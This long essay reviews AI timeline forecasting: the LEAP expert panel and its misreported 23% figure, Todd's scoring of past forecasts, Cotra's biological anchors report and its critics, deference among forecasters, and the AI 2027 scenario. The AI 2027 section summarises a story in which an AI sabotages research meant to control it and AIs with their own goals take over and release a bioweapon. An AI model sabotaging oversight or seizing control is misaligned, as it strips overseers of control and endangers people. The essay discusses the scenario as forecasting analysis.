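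Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than members of the public but failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute points out that the questions favored these rules, since many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but not enough to beat the trend rule. Accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-run risk, so it can't be used to judge whose views about 2100 are more reliable.

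### A monthly panel and a misreported percentage

In the summer of 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry, superforecasters and members of the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers can see who changes their mind and when. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests this may help separate real changes of opinion from noise.

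*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports early results in which most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from heads of AI companies. The median expert thought there was a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Experts disagreed widely, and each was also very unsure. Their disagreement and their individual uncertainty contributed about equally to the variation in the forecasts.

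The institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, and asked experts what percentage of panel members would say at that time that each one best matched reality. It then reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, a result that was widely quoted. In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025) pointed out that nobody had asked the experts for that probability. The percentage and the probability can be very different, since a forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

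The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. In a simplified version of the argument, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to say so anyway. The institute penalised the square of each error, which makes her best answer the weighted average, 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35%. If it had penalised the plain size of the error, her best answer would have been 20%, because that is the more likely outcome. Under the squared penalty, someone with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would have given rapid progress only about a 5% chance.

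Probably not many panel members did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread it. Some panel members probably gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, but nobody can now tell how many.

By early December the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by saying that researchers can score a prediction about the panel in 2030, when people may still be arguing about which scenario came true. It also said that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which titotal accepted because this was one of 18 questions. But the question was also one of the few about AI progress in general, and readers were especially likely to quote it. Titotal suggested also asking for the probability of the scenario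 itself, even though nobody could score the answer.

Bouchard also suspected an anchoring effect. Even the slow scenario had AI doing about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots loading dishwashers in some homes. Without a slower option, respondents might take that much progress for granted and adjust from there. A co-author of the report replied that panel members understood "best matching" to include anything slower, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already come true. Nobody tested for anchoring, which would have required a second version of the question with a slower scenario.

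Bouchard's other example of wording effects was the institute's own experiment on extinction estimates, the one with the lightning strike. The median was 5% among people who answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, among those who answered in the other format. The institute's author thought this was mainly a problem with measuring very low probabilities rather than with wording in general. On that view, estimates such as the superforecasters' 1% chance of AGI by 2030 need more caution than their 2060 median. A person who thinks something is very unlikely and has to answer in percentages may write 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero. It is unknown whether experienced forecasters are as easily swayed as the public.

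### What the panel expected in spring 2026

The panel's eighth set of questions, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included one on AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. (A footnote describes the standard differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

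The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median date was 2047.

Without that assumption the dates are later. Multiplying by the 80% gives experts roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their unconditional median is about 2057. (This is approximate, because it combines the medians of separate answers.)

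In 2022 the superforecasters expected advanced AI fourteen years later than the experts did, but they now expected AGI three years earlier than the experts. The people and the definitions had changed, so this isn't simply a change of mind. A better comparison comes from the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in the first and eighth rounds. They rated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Across both groups, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, as one would expect if they had started too low and were correcting.

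The panel also forecast time horizons. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's 80% time horizon as the length of software task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the questions opened. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

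An increase from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December means doubling about every seven months. That was METR's long-run trend since 2019, but by the spring of 2026 both the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the recent doubling time at about four months. At that pace, 1.5 hours would become about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

The same experts expected even slower growth later on. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which implies a doubling time of two and a half to three years, starting from 3.4 hours. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies a doubling time of about one to one and a half years. Growth might slow down if money, chips or good training tasks ran short. But people who underestimate exponential growth, as Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants did, would give similar answers, and we can't tell from the forecasts alone which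 is the reason.

### Scoring eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026, his article *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened. He is not a neutral judge, because he was assessing his own forecasts and had argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But his comparisons are specific enough to check, and some of them count against him.

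| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

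On both benchmarks, Todd's forecasts were higher than most other people's but still far too low. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders expected progress slightly too early.

The largest surprise was in research mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize standard until about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on the motion of fluids. Todd thinks the claim is probably right, though formal validation may take several years. He had expected a wider gap between AI answering hard questions with known answers and AI having new ideas.

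The timing of Todd's exercise makes forecasters look slower than they may turn out to be, because in October 2026 we can already know that a year-end forecast was too low, but not yet that it was too high. For example, Todd says his own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 might be too optimistic. But the timing can't explain the largest misses. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a full year before the deadline, AI had already scored more than twice what he predicted.

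Some forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in an earlier survey with the scores at the end of 2025. Respondents predicted 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They were close on most of the other benchmarks too, though they had to look only about a year ahead and knew that OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Their clearest miss was again an underestimate, 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

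Todd attributes his own slowness to uncertainty about the trend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. If a model's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 6 hours after eighteen months. If it doubles every four months, it reaches about 23 hours. A forecaster who splits the difference in the number of doublings predicts about 12 hours. She is wrong by about a factor of two whichever trend continues, and if the faster one does, she seems to have rejected the evidence for it.

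Splitting the difference was not obviously irrational in early 2025. Forecasters had about a year of data on the faster trend and several years on the slower one, so they had some reason to expect a return to the old pace. Nearly every benchmark depended on which trend continued, so dozens of misses in the same direction may reflect a single wrong guess. That excuse weakens as the faster trend continues, and the trend had lasted about two years by April 2026, when LEAP's experts were still forecasting a seven-month doubling.

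Todd's other explanation is closer to the psychology of exponential growth. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it reaches 64% after two and a half years, but someone who expects it to gain two points every six months predicts 12%. The doubling has to stop before 100%, so this mistake matters most while scores are low, when AI still seems far from mastering the benchmark.

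### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

The panel's AGI dates could still be right despite these misses. Benchmarks test skills that a computer can grade, and developers can train a model on vast numbers of problems with checkable answers. LEAP's definition of AGI requires strong performance in every mainly non-physical occupation, including those where nobody can write an answer key. A forecaster could believe without contradiction that AI would master mathematics by 2027 but take until 2050 to master management, teaching or diplomacy.

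A 2023 analysis on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found a similar split in forecasts from a cash-prize tournament on Metaculus, a site that combines predictions from anyone who wants to enter them. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures of AI.

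Cautious forecasters have done best on wider economic effects. Todd agreed with most of them that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, which makes the absence of job losses and faster growth more puzzling. But the cautious forecasters may have been right for the wrong reason. Any who expected small economic effects because they expected weak AI were wrong about the AI, and large effects may take longer to appear.

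There is still some reason to move the AGI dates earlier. If a forecaster's model of AI puts a result in 2030 and it arrives in 2026, the forecaster should reconsider the other dates that depend on that model. The case would be stronger if AI began to speed up AI research, because progress in mathematics and programming would then bring the other skills forward too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the round of questions LEAP devoted to this possibility. People who doubt that mechanism can accept every benchmark result without changing their AGI dates.

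In 2022, Metaculus forecasters expected advanced AI much sooner than the superforecasters did. On the day the tournament closed, the site's median date was 2028 for a weak form of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. Hadshar judges that the tournament's "advanced AI" falls between the two definitions, yet the superforecasters put it at 2060. Some teams had explicitly discounted Metaculus as too optimistic about AI. Forecasters with good records evidently disagreed with each other too. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team with a strong record, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, using a definition based on a Turing test.

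By July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of August 2028 for the weak form and October 2032 for the strong one. The strong date had moved up by about eight years, while the weak one was still in 2028 after nearly four years of surprises. Perhaps the forecasters on the weak question had already allowed for rapid progress. Or the date may depend on when someone runs the particular tests the question specifies, which nobody has much reason to do.

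The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including the Bostrom question. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would affirm that AGI exists by then, and the AI experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will be very weak evidence for the superforecasters, favouring them by only 99 to 91.

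## The biological anchors report and the people who relied on it

Most people in those surveys and tournaments gave their own judgment of when advanced AI would arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate the date. Her draft report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, and when someone could afford that much. It put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

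*Biological Anchors*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that Open Philanthropy called the report informal, though it ran to 169 pages and was likely to affect millions of dollars in grants. Open Philanthropy probably had most of the money in AI safety, so an AI timeline from one of its researchers was unusually influential.

### From brains to dates

Cotra uses "anchor" to mean a reference point chosen on purpose, not the unnoticed influence that psychologists study. She needed reference points because nobody had yet trained a transformative model. In an interview (AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2021), she defined such a model in terms of economic growth ten times faster than today's. The human brain was the only working example of general intelligence, so she asked how much computation had gone into producing it.

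Biological anchors differ widely depending on what one counts. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in its first thirty years. Animals' nervous systems performed more than 10^40 over the course of evolution. Another of Cotra's anchors used the size of the human genome.

The anchors in between are estimates of the computation needed to train an artificial neural network about as powerful as a brain. That depends on how many examples the network needs and on its "horizon", which is how long it has to work on each example before anyone can tell whether it did well. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but it might be weeks for learning to run a research project. In round figures, the network needs 10^16 operations for each second of work, and 10^13 examples. Training therefore takes 10^29 operations with a horizon of one second, and 10^35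 with a horizon of a million seconds, or about twelve days.

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra divided 90% of her weight among the biological anchors and kept 10% for the chance that all of them were far too low. She projected three trends: falling prices for computation, rising spending on the largest training runs, and better algorithms, which let a model learn as much from fewer operations. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the total weight on the targets that somebody could afford by then.

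In a simplified version of the calculation, the target is 10^35 operations, a trillion times the roughly 10^23 used to train GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at the report, puts the combined effect of Cotra's trends at a 3.6-fold increase in affordable computation each year. At that rate, a trillionfold increase takes between 21 and 22 years, so somebody could afford the target by about 2042.

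The report's own median is ten years later, partly because Cotra held back 10%, so the affordable targets have to account for 56% of the weight on the anchors before the overall chance reaches 50%. Another reason is that spending cannot keep multiplying for decades. Cotra thought it would become hard to raise quickly once developers were spending tens of billions of dollars on training.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

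Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He wrote it as a dialogue between himself and a series of forecasters, ending with a speaker called "OpenPhil" whose words he invented. The series starts in 1988 with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, bringing human-level AI. A supercomputer reached that speed in 2008, but without producing human-level AI.

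Yudkowsky's main argument was that brains and computers use computation so differently that one is almost no guide to the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year computers could draw 20 watts. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need given that knowledge. Moravec could graph the first but not the other two. Because knowledge mostly accumulates, anyone who assumes today's methods will probably overestimate the computing power needed.

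He also brought up Platt's law, a half-serious rule that any forecast, whenever it is made, puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of about 2050. Yudkowsky suggested that its "tunable underdetermined parameters" had let it arrive at a number that already sounded respectable. He had in mind the speed of algorithmic progress.

Yudkowsky's two complaints are in tension, because if the biological estimates carry no information, they can't also be predictably too late. He has "OpenPhil" make this point and partly concedes it, restating his position as two separate claims: we learn very little from the method, and his own view of AI happens to imply earlier dates.

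Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the report's purpose. It estimated the cost of one brute-force route to transformative AI. By the time anyone can afford that route, somebody may well have found a cheaper one, so Karnofsky treated the result as a soft upper limit rather than a precise estimate. Cotra had made the same argument in the report, but she thought other considerations pointed the other way, so she called her figures a rough central estimate. Most people who quoted "2050" were presumably using it in her sense, as a best guess. Karnofsky himself had encouraged this in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, where he called the method the best available for a "best guess estimate".

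Karnofsky answered the Platt's law objection by saying that the report did not force anyone to a thirty-year forecast. His own median was 2060, forty years after the report, and he knew several people who drew forecasts of fifteen years or less from the same analysis. He added that "a few decades" had been a good forecast for the last few decades. This assumes that AI will arrive roughly when he expects, which is what is in dispute. The historical evidence for the law is also weak. In one collection of past forecasts, the median was 25 years ahead, but only after an admittedly arbitrary cut that removed every date beyond 2100.

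Karnofsky made a more damaging remark in passing. He said that he, and to a lesser extent Cotra, tended to move their dates later than the analysis alone suggested, because a claim as strange as transformative AI bears the burden of proof. Critics mean much the same thing when they say forecasters are anchored on normality. As one of his readers pointed out, this is a poor rule for deciding what to do, because someone who prepares for an early date usually loses less by being wrong than someone who waits. It may still be a reasonable rule for deciding what to believe, since most dramatic predictions fail.

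### How far the inputs could move the date

The simplified path gives a rough test of Yudkowsky's suspicion. The table shows how far the date moves when one assumption changes at a time, and then when all the trends change together.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Target affordable by |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's trends, target of 10^35 | 3.6 times | 2042 |
| Target a thousand times lower | 3.6 times | 2036 |
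| Algorithms improve at the rate in Cotra's main source | 4.7 times | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve as fast as they have since 2020 | 8.3 times | 2033 |
| All trends as observed since 2020 | 10.7 times | 2032 |

The observed rates come from a 2025 review by John Crox, which Astral Codex Ten summarises. Crox compared the inputs to Cotra's model, and to Tom Davidson's later extension of it, with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She did not account for companies letting training runs go on for longer. Her large error was on algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%.

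Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 model had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower pace for transformative AI, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark but not to a kind of model that nobody has trained. That adjustment adds about four years of delay on the simplified path. The choice of benchmark adds another five years. Matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task, and later research found that algorithms can seem to improve ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

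Yudkowsky therefore picked the right input to distrust. He had also proposed a way to check it. If algorithmic progress only halves the computing power needed every two or three years, programmers using the techniques of 2006 should have been able to build a program that played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat champions a decade later. He thought this was plainly false.

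This doesn't show that Cotra steered towards 2050. She gave reasons for slowing the trend, said she had spent the least time on this input, and warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment. If she had wanted a particular date, she could also have moved the forecast much more by changing the anchors' weights. At her growth rate, somebody could have afforded the 10^24 operations of a human upbringing by about 2022, but not the evolutionary total until after 2050. Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of anchors mattered little, because the highest and lowest cancelled out and the middle one alone gives nearly the same dates. But they cancel only because Cotra judged that they should be weighted fairly evenly.

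The numbers do support a complaint about false precision. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, noted that the model used single values for algorithmic progress and for the rate at which computation gets cheaper, when it should have used ranges. A range for algorithmic progress that included 200% a year would have put far more probability on the early 2030s. Instead, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median in current discussion.

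Yudkowsky's predictions about the technology were less accurate. He suspected that models built like GPT-3 would improve only a little beyond it, and if AGI took until 2040, he expected researchers to reach it by a quite different route. So far, progress has come largely from the growth in computing power and efficiency that Cotra's model describes.

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version of the model, the median was 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the method was sound and one parameter ruined the result, since 2030 fits what informed people now expect. But this only checks one forecast against others. The error in the estimate of algorithmic progress can be measured, but nobody can yet say how wrong Cotra's median of 2052 was. If transformative AI arrives in 2045, that median will have been closer than many of today's, despite the bad input.

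### The revision to 2040

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022) moved her median for transformative AI to 2040. It gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier, she had put the chance by 2036 at 15%. Her odds for 2036 had therefore roughly tripled, which implies that she treated what she had seen and worked out since then as about three times as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2036 as if it wasn't.

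Her most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for a transformative model. She had been picturing one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon help build ones that could do the rest. Such a model might also need only short horizons, because writing code gives quick feedback and the first transformative systems would not need to learn wholly new skills as efficiently as people do.

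Other reasons had more to do with data. She had underestimated the computation that a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and correcting this moves the simplified path forward by a little under two years. Deep learning had kept improving with scale when it might have stalled, and models had beaten forecasters' expectations on several benchmarks. But most of the revision seems to have come from thinking harder about the question, which somebody could have done in 2020.

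The report's assumption about algorithmic progress got little attention, though it would prove to be the most inaccurate input. A reader asked Cotra whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, because he had heard that, according to newer data, it doubled every year, but even that rate was too slow.

Cotra's 2022 revision counts against Platt's law. A forecaster who always says thirty years would have said 2052 that year, but Cotra said 2040.

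### Pressure to be late, and pressure to be early

After Astral Codex Ten published its retrospective, some commenters asked whether social pressure had kept people at Open Philanthropy from forecasting earlier dates. One wrote there that he used to suspect forecasters of giving early dates because they hoped to live to see AGI. He now thought the bias had been toward late dates, even if Cotra was not consciously affected. Another commenter warned against paranoia and admitted that the idea is very hard to disprove. But he or she thought it more reasonable to question a major funder's work this way than independent work, particularly as several of the funder's reports seemed to have similar problems.

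The suspicion has some basis. Even without instructions from anyone, an organisation that wants governments and universities to take it seriously has a reason to avoid dates that sound wild, and grantees have a reason not to stray too far from their funders' views. However, Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy had released the report as a draft for comment and never pushed it as an official position. The report also recorded that some of its technical advisers thought the probabilities too low, which would be surprising if the organisation were enforcing a late date. But these statements come from interested parties and concern open disagreement, so they can't rule out a quieter wish to sound sensible.

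In her 2022 update, Cotra described pressures both for and against shortening her timelines. She worried that a big revision would make her earlier self look unreasonable, which gave her an incentive to revise slowly. But most of her friends already believed in short timelines at a gut level, and her career choices looked better if they were right. For two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and almost none that they were too early, though most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have said they were too early. She also spent most of her time imagining fast futures and hardly any imagining slow ones.

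If a consensus that AI would arrive late did influence her, it was the consensus of the wider world, and her immediate circle was pushing her toward earlier dates. Grantees and other staff were in a different position, so this doesn't settle the question for them.

It is also uncertain how much harm the late date did. Cotra wrote that an earlier date should in theory move money towards AI risk, but that Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on it and lacked people to find and assess grants. The main change she expected in her own behaviour was to be "more forceful and less sheepish" about urgency when recruiting.

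Yudkowsky later summarized his reply to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew the date, that her premises were clearly false, and that, if she insisted on knowing the direction of her error, her timelines were too long. One critic objected that he was claiming too much credit for modesty. Forecasts that are only hinted at are much harder to prove wrong than published numbers, but the critic thought Yudkowsky's public bets and remarks had implied a date of about 2028 to 2030. If dangerous AI arrives after 2037, the critic argued, that implied forecast will have done worse than Cotra's explicit one.

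### How one report becomes many opinions

When Cotra revised her timeline, other people revised theirs too. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) announced her new median on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and calculation. One reader asked Stein-Perlman to put the word "median" in the title, or to mention the 15% chance by 2030, so that nobody would conclude they were safe until 2040.

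Deference of this kind is often sensible. Cotra had worked on her report for over a year, and someone who spends an afternoon on the question is unlikely to do better. But people can become overconfident when they count opinions without asking where they came from. Suppose a newcomer thinks that transformative AI is equally likely to come before or after 2040. An analyst's report favours the later period by 2 to 1, which should raise her probability for it to 67%. Then three colleagues tell her that they also expect it after 2040. If they all got this view from the report, she has learned nothing new. But if she treats each colleague's view as independent evidence as strong as the report, she ends up with odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

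In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that many people concerned with AI risk would state a timeline when asked, but that few had worked one out themselves and hardly any said whether they had. They might all be updating on one another's timelines while all the knowledge came from the same ten or so people, which would make them overconfident.

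In an information cascade, the extreme case of the statistical herding that Ottaviani and Sørensen described, each new opinion adds no information. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a review of forecasts by the research group Convergence Analysis, found that most of the recent medians fell 10 to 40 years ahead. It gave cascades and Platt's law as reasons not to read too much into the agreement.

Karnofsky called Cotra's report the biggest influence on his own timeline apart from his trust in other people, and forecasters on Metaculus could read it too. Anyone who averaged Cotra's date, Karnofsky's date and the Metaculus median may have counted one analysis three times without realizing it.

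In October 2022 Clarke asked users of the forum and of LessWrong, a related site, whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Ninety-one people answered. Clarke (2023) reports in *Deference on AI timelines* that the two most frequent answers were the respondent's own independent impression and Ajeya Cotra. Respondents gave Metaculus less weight than he had expected.

The sample was small and anyone could join it, so it can't show how common deference was in the field. People with their own views may have been keener to answer, and some of the people whom fewer respondents named probably deferred to Cotra themselves. Both would make the survey understate her influence. Respondents also had to decide what counted as an independent impression. One reader of the results said that even when he thought he had his own view, it was heavily influenced by Cotra saying 2040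 or 2050 and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, saying five to seven years. He said he would have given their methods less weight if he were seeing them for the first time.

Clarke's remedy is for people to keep two dates separate: the one they would give from their own reasoning alone, and the one they would act on after taking other people's views into account. The first is the one to use when pooling opinions, because it adds something that other people's estimates don't already contain, while the second is the better guide to a decision. Someone with no independent view can say so. In one of Clarke's sample statements, the speaker admits to simply following Cotra, who appears to have thought about the question more than anyone else.

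Another of his examples is harder to classify. A person puts her own numbers into the biological anchors model, thinks for half an hour and gets a median of 2030, but hasn't studied the model enough to know whether she accepts its assumptions. She chose her inputs independently but used Cotra's method. If ten people had done this in 2021 and all kept the default rate of algorithmic progress, their medians would have differed but all contained the same mistake.

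## AI 2027: a warning with a year in its title

Cotra's report gave a probability for every year, but many readers came away with a single date. In April 2025 another group of forecasters put a single year in the title of a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone in 2030.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. His main co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, and Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher. Romeo Dean worked on computing power and security, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the drafts to make them more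 engaging. Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, in which he foresaw export controls on AI chips, $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step in text.

### From coding assistants to superintelligence

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In 2025 its AI agents look impressive in demonstrations but are unreliable, and few people use them. By early 2026 the agents have made OpenBrain's work on algorithms 50% faster, so a week of research achieves what would take a week and a half without AI. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI projects, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model.

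In March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. It runs 200,000 copies. These only quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress, because other parts of research limit it, but each generation of AI helps build the next. Within about a year of automating coding, OpenBrain has AI that is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

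Before the AI becomes that capable, staff find signs that it is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. A committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to carry on or slow down, and the story splits at this point. In the "race" ending, AIs with goals of their own gradually come to run the economy and the government, and in 2030 they release a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer design, which works.

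In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team added the second ending partly because a single ending might have made them look too confident. They also tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but they could not find one with believable politics, so the published good ending still requires a lot of luck.

### Why they wrote a story

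AI 2027 is written as a story, with numerical forecasts in the appendices. Lifland thought that people who warned of an AI takeover rarely worked out what one would look like. When the events are laid out in order, a critic can point to the step that seems wrong. Lifland also expected a story to feel more real than an abstract argument and to keep more people reading to the end.

AI 2027 found a wide audience. In the week of its release, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) introduced it to newspaper readers in Malaysia. The Croatian news site tportal, citing the Guardian, reported that US vice-president JD Vance referred to it indirectly in an interview that May, while talking about the AI race with China. If so, the story had reached the top of the US government within weeks, though a passing reference does not show that it changed any decision.

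Detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to be true. If a scenario contains ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is only 11%. Some details in *AI 2027* were much less likely than 80%. For example, the team had to give its AIs specific goals, and Lifland recalled putting the chance of the ones they chose at perhaps 10% or 20%. Readers who find each step plausible may overestimate the chance of the whole story, just as people overestimated the chance of seven likely draws in a row in the marble experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported.

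A story in which the most likely thing always happens would also be misleading. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month of something "super crazy". A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month would leave such events out, yet the chance of at least one over two years is 52%. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more of them, although each would have given critics something to mock.

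### The likeliest year and the median

A story also has to be set at a particular time, so it can't show a range of dates. The authors chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, or close to it. That is different from thinking AGI would probably arrive by then.

Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 17% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years.

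| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 17% | 27% |
| 2028 | 14% | 41% |
| 2029 | 11% | 52% |

Her most likely year, or mode, is 2027. Her median is late 2029, when her cumulative probability that AGI has arrived passes 50%. She could honestly write a story set in 2027 while being 73% confident that the year would end without AGI. The mode often comes before the median in timeline forecasts, because AGI can't arrive before the present but could arrive far in the future.

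When Kokotajlo and Lifland began the first draft of AI 2027 in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They kept the original timeline because, according to Lifland, moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting.

Alexander hinted at the difference when he announced the scenario on Astral Codex Ten, in a post titled *Introducing AI 2027* and subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The authors also stressed their uncertainty on the website. But they did not add a plain statement to the introduction until November 2025, seven months after publication, when they wrote that 2027 had been their modal year and their medians were somewhat later.

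### Later, then sooner

The authors have kept publishing forecasts since then. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder is a lesser milestone, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All dates are medians, and the AGI dates for April 2026 are approximate. A dash means no comparable figure is given here.

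| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

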